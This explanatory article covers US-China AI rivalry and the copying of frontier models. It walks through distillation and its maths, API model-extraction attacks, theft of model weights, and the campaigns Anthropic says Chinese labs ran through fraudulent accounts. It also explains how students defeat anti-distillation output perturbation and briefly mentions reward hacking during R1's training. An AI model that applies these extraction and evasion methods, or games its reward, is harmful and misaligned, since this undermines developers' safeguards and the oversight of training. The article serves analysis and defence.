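# US-China competition in AI and the copying of frontier models

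## The rivals, their models and what could leak

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time. Since early 2025, American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models, mostly by collecting the text those models produce and training their own models on it. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies jointly made the same accusation, which Beijing rejected. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, Chinese officials replied that many AI companies use the technique, asked Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations" and said it was pursuing a monopoly of the AI industry.

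The dispute matters to governments because the United States has tried to slow Chinese AI mainly through export controls on advanced chips. A Chinese company that can query a model trained on those chips may get part of their benefit without owning them. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that after years of controlling the inputs to AI, Washington may now have to treat the outputs as a form of technology transfer too.

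### Models, weights and outputs

A large language model is an enormous collection of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the prediction slightly better. It repeats this on trillions of words. Later rounds train the model to answer questions and follow instructions. Many newer models also write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer.

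Whoever holds a model's weights can run and alter it. Everyone else has to go through the developer's servers, using an app or an API, a paid interface that lets other software send requests and receive outputs. American labs generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers, Scientific American explains, so customers can use the models without having the weights. But customers do receive the text these models produce, and text from a strong model is good material for training another.

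Suppose a furniture retailer receives thousands of customer emails a day and wants software to sort them. It could pay for a large model to read every one. Or it could have the large model sort 50,000 old emails once, with a line of explanation for each, and then train a small, cheap model on those examples until it gives much the same answers. This procedure is called distillation, and the large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. The retailer gets a model that does this one job nearly as well as the teacher, without ever seeing the teacher's weights.

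That practice is uncontroversial. Distillation becomes contentious when the student model belongs to a competitor and the questions cover mathematics, programming and everything else the teacher model does well. Asia Financial, drawing on Reuters, reported in January 2025 that several American companies, including OpenAI, forbid such use in their terms of service. Covert distillation is the use of disguised access to get around that ban.

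Testers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One popular benchmark uses problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest whose answers are whole numbers, so a program can mark them. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one index. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led that index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

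### Who builds them, and who gives them away

The leading American developers are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and SpaceXAI also compete near the top.

The Chinese field is more crowded. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models in a wide range of sizes. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup founded in 2023, makes Kimi. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM series, and MiniMax is based in Shanghai. ByteDance, which created TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot.

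Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, while most of the leading American ones are closed. Taipei Times (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent billions of dollars on infrastructure and charge for their best services. If they published their weights, any cloud company could sell the same models for little more than the cost of running them. A closed developer can also refuse dangerous requests, ban accounts, or withhold a model altogether. Developers who publish their weights give up most of that control, because users can retrain the model until its safeguards are gone.

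It is less clear why Chinese companies give so much away. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, stresses a feedback loop: free weights and low prices attract users, users adapt and improve the models, and better models attract more users. By March 2026, outside developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation focuses instead on the state's interests. It argues that open weights hedge against American chip bans, expand China's domestic chip industry and carry Chinese technical standards into poorer countries. Xinhua, China's official news agency, argues in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) that closed models create an oligopoly and that Chinese releases offer poorer nations a way around it.

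Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, add other reasons: prestige, the wish to undercut American companies' revenue, and low training costs, which they attribute partly to distillation. A company that paid less for a model does lose less by giving it away, but the argument assumes that copying saved Chinese developers a lot of money, which is disputed.

These motives can all operate at once, and there is no obvious way to tell how much each one matters. Imitation clearly also played a part. According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, Meta's Llama series was the best known of the open-weight models before January 2025, when DeepSeek's success set off a wave of Chinese ones. Baidu, which had been pursuing a closed strategy, began to publish weights, though Alibaba had been developing Qwen long before, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond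 DeepSeek* notes.

The division between closed American models and open Chinese ones has never been strict. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, and Alibaba kept its largest model of that year closed. Webster noted in August 2026, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that observers had predicted since early 2025 that Beijing would end the open releases, but the releases had continued. That may now be changing. In October China's commerce ministry proposed export limits on AI tools capable of serious cyberattacks, and possible restrictions on "world-leading" language models. Alibaba then released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

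### DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

The present dispute began on January 20, 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which it described as on par with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, programming and reasoning. OpenAI had introduced o1 in late 2024, and it was the best known of the first models to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek (2025) published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, along with a technical report and six smaller models distilled from R1. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens (fragments of words) through its API. In the announcement, DeepSeek also told readers to "Distill & commercialize freely!" and allowed customers to train their own models on R1's outputs, which OpenAI does not let its competitors do with its models.

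A week later, on Monday, January 27, shares in Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, fell 17%, erasing roughly $600 billion in market value, and the Nasdaq Composite fell more than 3% (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*). By then, DeepSeek's free app had passed ChatGPT in downloads on Apple's App Store. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

Investors were most frightened by how little DeepSeek said it had spent. It put the cost of training V3, the model on which it built R1, at $5.6 million, while American companies were spending billions. These figures weren't comparable, because DeepSeek's covered one training run and left out earlier research and experiments, as O'Brien and Chan (2025) pointed out in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?*. High-Flyer had also said in 2022 that it owned a cluster of 10,000 of Nvidia's more powerful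 chips. DeepSeek later added that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000. Rival models probably cost tens of millions of dollars each, according to an estimate in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. So DeepSeek was several times cheaper, which is impressive but far less than the thousandfold difference suggested by comparing its millions with American companies' billions.

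Copying was another possible explanation for the low price. Bloomberg, as quoted by 404 Media, reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had taken data from OpenAI's technology without authorization. OpenAI said that companies in China were "constantly trying to distill" American models, but declined to give details when Nolan asked about evidence against DeepSeek (*DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*, 2025). David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said on Fox News on January 28 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he did not describe that evidence.

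The next day, at his Senate confirmation hearing, Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, said of DeepSeek, "They stole things. They broke in" (Delaney, 2025). He was more specific in one answer, transcribed in Rev's *Howard Lutnick Confirmation Hearing*, saying that DeepSeek relied on Meta's open platform and had bought Nvidia's chips in bulk while finding ways around the rules. China, he said, should "stop using our tools to compete with us". Lutnick conflated separate issues, as has much of the later debate. Meta gives Llama away, so using it is not a break-in, and evading chip controls is a different offence from distilling a model.

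Very little of the evidence was public. Many people who tried DeepSeek's chatbot found that it sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told O'Brien and Chan that the most likely reason was training data harvested from millions of ChatGPT conversations. But chatbots often make false statements about themselves, and this one could also have learned the name from the web, which by 2024 was full of text that ChatGPT had written. DeepSeek's researchers give the latter explanation in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They write that they trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that they did not include those answers deliberately.

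The better evidence about R1 is its training method. Guo and colleagues first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by trial and error. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and for mathematics a program checked which were right. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers that scored above the group's average and less likely to produce the rest, in proportion to each answer's distance from the average in standard deviations. If 4 of the 16 are right, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, each right answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. This stage used no worked solutions from people or other models. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

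Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face, reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He told Scientific American that he could not completely rule out that R1 was trained on OpenAI examples, but that other labs' attempts to replicate the method suggested DeepSeek had not needed them. OpenAI had also hidden o1's full reasoning traces from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied them through the API. Nolan noted that the visible answers might still have helped.

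This does not clear DeepSeek entirely. Unlike R1-Zero, R1 also learned from thousands of written-out examples of reasoning and from a further round of training on chosen answers. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that does not rule out help from other OpenAI text. The researchers also say that trial and error works because the base model can already produce plausible attempts, an ability they credit to the mathematics, code and reasoning in its training data. R1 therefore probably benefited indirectly from OpenAI's models. But covert distillation is not needed to explain R1's reasoning ability, and neither OpenAI nor Sacks produced evidence at the time that DeepSeek had done it.

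The release did show how well distillation works when a developer uses its own model as the teacher. With fewer than a million samples from R1, DeepSeek greatly improved much smaller models, some of them built on Llama, and it rated the two largest as equal to OpenAI's o1-mini. Asia Financial concluded that an American service with hundreds of millions of users could easily miss that much traffic. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks compared the practice to carmakers buying and examining one another's engines. The investor Lutz Finger told O'Brien and Chan that OpenAI's complaint was ironic or even hypocritical, because the industry had trained its own models on news articles against the publishers' terms.

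In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was using new, disguised methods to extract outputs from OpenAI's models, the Taipei Times reported. Two months later, in written testimony to the same committee, Mahmood described R1 as the product of the first highly publicized "distillation attack". By then, some in Washington regarded the claim that Sacks had made without details in January 2025 as settled fact.

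### The chain of claims

The case against Chinese developers now extends well beyond R1 and includes several claims that a person can accept or doubt separately. The first is that Chinese companies gather the outputs of American models in large quantities and against the rules. Most of the evidence is in the account records of the companies that run those models. The second is that a student model can learn something valuable from these outputs. The small models distilled from R1 show that this is possible, but a developer's flagship model may have less to gain.

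The gain then has to narrow the gap between Chinese and American models further than Chinese engineers would with their own methods, published research and whatever chips they can get. The narrower gap also has to make the United States or the world less safe. OpenAI argues that it does, partly because safeguards often disappear when a competitor copies a model's abilities.

Governments get involved last, through chip rules, sanctions, diplomacy and demands that AI companies verify their customers' identities. A source at a major AI lab told Reuters in January 2025 that strict identity checks were the only way to stop distillation. Even perfect checks would remove only the speed-up that Chinese developers had been getting from copied outputs.

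## How a model's abilities can be copied or stolen

Distillation began as a way for companies to shrink their own models, and the original method needs information that an API customer does not get. A competitor has to use a cruder version, which copies some abilities very well and others hardly at all. A competitor could also try to get the model itself, either by stealing the files or by calculating the weights from the model's answers, though nobody has shown that the calculation works for a whole large language model.

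### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. A classifier, such as a program that recognises objects in photographs, scores every possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton and his co-authors pointed out that the probabilities of the wrong answers contain information that the correct label alone does not. For example, a good classifier will hardly ever mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still far more likely to do that than to mistake the car for a carrot.

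The trouble is that these probabilities are often so tiny that they barely affect the student's training. So the developer flattens them, using a setting called the temperature, T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of answer i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over all the answers. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher T brings them closer together.

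Suppose the teacher scores an image of a handwritten 2, giving 8 to "2", 4 to "3" and 0 to "7". At T = 1 the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. At T = 4 they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The order hasn't changed, but the student now gets a clear signal that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

The student computes its own probabilities, qᵢ, at the same temperature. Training then reduces the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch that is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's:

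L_soft = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

Suppose the student's scores are 4, 0 and 0. At T = 4 its probabilities are 57.6%, 21.2% and 21.2%, and the loss is 0.886, compared with 0.832 for a perfect match. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, so the next training step raises the scores for "2" and "3" and lowers the score for "7". Training on the label alone would have lowered the scores for "3" and "7" equally.

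When the developer also knows the right answers, it can add the ordinary loss against the true label, computed at T = 1:

L = (1 − w) · T² · L_soft + w · L_label

Hinton and his co-authors generally got the best results with a small w, which gives the teacher's probabilities more weight than the labels. The slopes from the first term shrink roughly as 1/T², so the factor T² keeps the teacher's influence from falling as the temperature rises.

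They tested this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on the labels made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another trial, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against the "3" category, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

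*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) proves that distilling a model can require far fewer resources than learning the same task from scratch. But some of its algorithms read the teacher's weights, which an outside competitor does not have.

### When only the text comes back

A language model chooses each token it writes from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 100,000 tokens in GPT-4's case. A company that distills its own model can record the probability of every option at each step, but a customer normally receives only the chosen token.

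The remaining method is supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary training on the teacher's sampled answers. The student receives the question and the teacher's answer so far, and the loss is −log q, where q is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token. Developers use the same calculation to train models on web pages.

Each token is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities, so with enough samples the student would in principle learn the same probabilities by this method. But one draw gives much less information than the full list. In the example, the teacher at T = 1 would answer "7" about once in 3,000 tries, so the customer would have to ask the same question thousands of times to learn what the full list shows at once.

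The length of the text partly makes up for this, because a worked solution of 5,000 tokens provides 5,000 examples of which token should come next. The customer also chooses the questions, can discard bad answers, and can train a student model whose design and vocabulary differ completely from the teacher's.

### What is worth collecting

Finished answers are the easiest outputs to get, and they teach a student model what a good response contains and how to set it out. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Reuters found this and other openly published cases in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

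For hard problems, reasoning traces are more useful for training a student model than answers alone. The answer to a contest problem may be a single number, which gives almost no information about how to find it, while the trace includes the false starts, checks and corrections. American labs therefore hide their reasoning models' traces or show short summaries instead. But *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that students trained on the summaries that commercial frontier models provide still gained a meaningful amount of ability.

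Records of tool use are useful for training agents, which are models that run commands, read the results, edit files and try again when something fails. Such a log gives the student model an example of what to do at each step, including after a mistake. Developers usually calculate the loss only on the agent's actions, because the student doesn't need to predict the computer's output. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described a similar method, The Straits Times reported. They used GPT-4o's plans for coordinating several programming agents to train a smaller model to do the coordinating.

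A teacher can also grade the student's work. Suppose the student writes four versions of a market analysis, and the teacher uses a rubric to score them 9, 6, 6 and 3 out of ten. Under the formula DeepSeek used for right and wrong answers in R1's training, the best version gets a weight of +1.41, the middle two 0 and the worst −1.41. The student then becomes more likely to write as it did in the best version. This gives the student practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which it doesn't get when it trains only on the teacher's text.

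Grades from a model are less trustworthy than those from a program that checks answers, though. DeepSeek used its own V3 as a judge when it built a scoring model for R1's training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that V3 compared each pair of answers four times, in random order, and that the researchers kept only the pairs with a clear winner. They used scores for general helpfulness only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step training stage, because they had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without getting better at the task.

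Finally, reinforcement learning needs many tasks and a way to check each attempt, and a strong model can write both. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming-contest websites that do not publish their test data. Its older model V2.5 wrote programs to generate test inputs, and the researchers kept the inputs that caught errors in solutions they knew were wrong.

DeepSeek did this grading and task-writing with its own models, but a developer could use a competitor's instead. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the Chinese labs it accuses sought reasoning, rubric grades and tool use, among other things, and that distillers may also want tens of thousands of practice tasks. Grades and tasks don't put the teacher's wording into the student's answers, so this kind of copying would be hard to spot in the finished model.

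### How DeepSeek distilled R1

The best-documented example of distilling a reasoning model is DeepSeek's distillation of its own R1 into six smaller models. DeepSeek used the same 804,745 training examples for R1 and the smaller models. About 600,000 of them were reasoning problems, nearly all in mathematics and programming. A partly trained version of R1 answered each problem several times, and the researchers kept only correct answers, dropping those whose reasoning mixed languages or was hard to read. The other 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks.

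The average example was 5,355 tokens long, for a total of about 4.3 billion tokens. At R1's launch price, a customer could have bought that much output for less than $10,000, though the attempts DeepSeek threw away would have cost extra.

DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on this collection, without reinforcement learning afterwards. For comparison, it also trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

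| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning by about 26 points on problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest, and DeepSeek described it as the more economical method. The smallest student model, with only 1.5 billion weights, scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but did much worse in science and programming.

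### What imitation misses

In 2023, researchers mostly found that models trained to imitate others gave superficially convincing answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, paid raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

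But on tests with known answers, which covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitators did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data didn't help. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters often missed their factual errors.

In one experiment that did work, the researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 examples in the style of a single benchmark of factual questions. A student model trained on those examples came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that benchmark. The researchers concluded that imitating a model on a narrow task is feasible, but that matching it broadly would take an enormous and varied collection of outputs or a better base model (the model before fine-tuning).

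R1's distillation contradicts this less than it seems to. DeepSeek's collection was almost 30 times as large as the biggest one in the 2023 study, it included full reasoning traces, and the researchers had checked the answers to the reasoning problems. The Qwen models were also much better starting points. But three quarters of the examples were mathematics or programming, so this was still fairly narrow imitation. The distilled models did gain ability, because a model can't solve contest problems just by copying another model's style.

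The traces of the strongest models can be too terse for a weaker student. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (September 2026) gave traces written by some models to other models and measured how much those models improved at mathematics. It suggests that the most compressed traces leave out the steps that a weaker model cannot fill in. This might explain why a stronger teacher does not always produce a better student, though the study did not train any students to test this.

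A result from October supports the same conclusion and is worse news for labs that hide their models' reasoning traces. *TraceForge* (2026) reports training a small Qwen model on finished answers from frontier models and on reasoning that another program had reconstructed in the Qwen family's own style. The small model did better with this reconstructed reasoning than with the real traces of Anthropic's Fable 5. It also beat the same model trained on the traces and answers of Qwen3.8-Max, the family's strongest member, by 21 and 35 points on two benchmarks. Hiding traces therefore offers less protection than it did when OpenAI introduced o1.

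Providers can also alter their outputs to make them less useful for training. Allouah and colleagues treat this as a game. Let v be how much an output would help the student. The provider's best move is to multiply the probability of each output by e^(−λv), where λ depends on how far it is willing to depart from its normal answers. The student's best move is to multiply the weight of each output in its training by e^(ηv), where η depends on how selective it can be. These factors work against each other and would cancel if λ and η were equal.

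Real students can only estimate v, and they can't put weight on outputs they never received. But this simple reweighting still raised students' accuracy by roughly half on two mathematics benchmarks, compared with students that trained on all the altered outputs equally. Earlier studies had tested such defences only against students that weighted the outputs equally, which made the defences look stronger than they are.

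### What the student still has to supply

The quality of the base model matters a great deal. Six student models trained on the same R1 collection scored from 28.9% on AIME, for the smallest, to 72.6%, for the Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Gudibande and colleagues had already found that using a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

A base model is expensive to make. DeepSeek trained V3's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,400 times as many as in the R1 collection. A developer can avoid that cost by starting from someone else's open-weight model, as DeepSeek did for its small student models, but a company that wants its own frontier model generally has to pay for training a base model. The Straits Times notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

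Reinforcement learning adds to the cost. R1-Zero, the experimental version that learned by trial and error, generated about 5.3 million answers during training, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. Imitation alone does not train a student model to outperform its teacher, and *TraceForge* describes the teacher's capability as the ceiling for the student's. DeepSeek similarly concluded that distillation is cheap and effective, but that going further may take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

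Distillation and reinforcement learning work well together because of how R1's training assigned its weights. If all 16 of a model's attempts at a problem are wrong, they all score the same, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set, it will get at least one right answer in 16 attempts on only 15% of them. If distillation first raises its success rate to 10%, that share becomes 81%. Copied traces can therefore help a developer beyond the direct improvement in scores, by letting its own reinforcement learning get started on harder problems.

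DeepSeek had a similar difficulty. Its early reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion weights brought no meaningful gains on AIME, as the answers grew longer and more repetitive. But a model can get past this difficulty without copying. A mathematics model with 7 billion weights, which Alibaba released before o1 existed, improved through reinforcement learning alone. It scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had tuned in the usual way.

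### Calculating the weights from the answers

Distillation produces a new model that behaves somewhat like the old one. If a model is simple enough, a customer can work out its actual parameters. Tramèr and colleagues showed this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), using the commercial services of BigML and Amazon.

Take a program that predicts from two facts about a borrower, x₁ and x₂, whether the borrower will repay a loan, and that reports its confidence p. In a common type of model, called logistic regression,

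log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

A customer who submits data on three different borrowers gets three equations with three unknowns, and can solve for w₁, w₂ and b with school algebra. If the service returns only "yes" or "no" instead of p, the customer can't set up these equations but can still train a new model on the answers. The 2016 study found this less effective but still potentially harmful. API customers who distill a language model do much the same thing, training a new model on the text the original returns.

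This algebra does not scale to large language models, which have billions of weights in many layers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) has come closest. It recovered a model's last layer, the table of weights that converts the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The method works because the internal state contains far fewer numbers (2,048, for example) than the vocabulary has tokens (tens of thousands). The scores, one for each token, can therefore vary in only 2,048 independent ways. If a customer collects the scores for more than 2,048 different prompts, the number of independent directions among them stops rising at 2,048. That number is the model's width. A further step recovers the layer itself, apart from an ambiguity that no number of queries could remove.

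Recovering the whole layer cost under $20 for each of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. For the much more widely used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers found the width for under $200 and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost less than $2,000. They had told the affected companies about the weakness, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

The last layer is a small part of a model and can't answer a question on its own. In the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's first LLaMA, it would hold about 131 million weights, under 2% of the total. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists other isolated pieces that researchers had recovered through such attacks, including the rule a service uses to pick each token. None of this comes close to a working copy of a frontier model, so distillation remains the practical way to copy one through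 its API.

### Stealing the files

Someone who obtains a model's weights has the whole model. They need enough chips to run it, but no strong base model or further training. V3's 671 billion weights, at one byte each, would fit on a portable drive.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, examines how developers could prevent the theft of model weights. It identifies 38 ways of attacking a developer, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws, and sets out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attackers a developer could probably stop.

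| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources of such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

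RAND's advice included keeping the weights on a few tightly controlled systems and reducing the number of people with access. RAND judged that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that getting there would probably require help from national security agencies. It therefore did not expect an American developer to be able to keep China's government out if that government made the developer's model one of its top priorities.

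No company has publicly confirmed that anyone stole the weights of a leading closed model, but less advanced models have leaked. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA online, when Meta was still giving them only to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. The lack of confirmed thefts of leading models is limited evidence that none has happened, because a state that had stolen one would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not know.

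The best-known criminal case involving AI secrets and China was about hardware and software for training models. Linwei Ding joined Google as an engineer in 2019 and copied confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. While still at Google, Ding took part in investor meetings for a Chinese technology company, Rongshu, and then founded another, Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document said of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

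In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice, in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, presented the case as theft for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August but upheld the verdict on trade secrets. He ruled that there was not enough evidence that Ding had known or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, which the law requires for espionage.

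Prosecutors still wanted a sentence of nearly six years, Atkins (2026) reported in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. On September 1, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day. The standard range was zero to six months, but the judge considered that too light for what Mint quotes as a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

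Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

Plans like these could help a company build a better data centre, but it would still have to buy the chips and train a model. Stolen weights would be useful immediately, but they would go out of date as the developer released better models. The thief would then have to break in again to get the newer weights. A company that distills through an API can start querying a new model on the day it comes out.

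## The campaigns American companies describe, and the evidence for them

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic made the first of three disclosures that supply most of the figures in the public debate. It described an operation to collect Claude's answers, which it believes MiniMax ran. Anthropic said it was already watching the operation when it released a new Claude model, and that nearly half of the traffic moved to the new model within 24 hours.

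### Anthropic's figures

In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each made up of a request and the reply. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so by its account all three had broken its regional rules as well as its terms of service.

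MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, mostly about programming and tool use. Anthropic identified the company from request metadata (the technical details sent with each request) and from the infrastructure behind the traffic, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product roadmap. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types for over 3.4 million exchanges. Its requests covered agents, programming, data analysis and computer vision, and the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

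DeepSeek's total was only about 150,000 requests, less than a fifth of the number of examples it had used to fine-tune R1. But their purpose was unusually clear. Some asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces a reasoning trace to train on. Others asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, or to write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. The accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers.

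The second disclosure was a June 10 letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. In the letter, which Reuters saw, Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). The operators targeted Claude's abilities in agentic reasoning, software engineering and long tasks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. An Anthropic spokesperson declined to go into detail.

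Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on September 10, reports much larger numbers and accuses seven Chinese companies. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before answering, and Alibaba allegedly used the results to train three generations of Qwen. This period overlaps the one in the June letter by about five weeks, so the two totals can't be added.

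Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and passing off Claude's answers as their own. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek picked out customers who were using other companies' coding tools. One of these customers was working with data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry, and the forwarded requests exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

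According to the same report, Z.ai fed captured reasoning traces back through Claude to clean them up for training. Before releasing GLM-5.3, it also wrote hacking puzzles, had another American lab's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. Xiaomi, the phone maker, replayed its own users' conversations and coding sessions through Claude to produce better versions for training.

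The table gives Anthropic's totals, which are all lower bounds. Because the periods differ so much in length, the last column gives the average per day.

| Company | Disclosed in | Period, 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | 150,000 | – |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | 3.4 million | – |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | 13 million | – |
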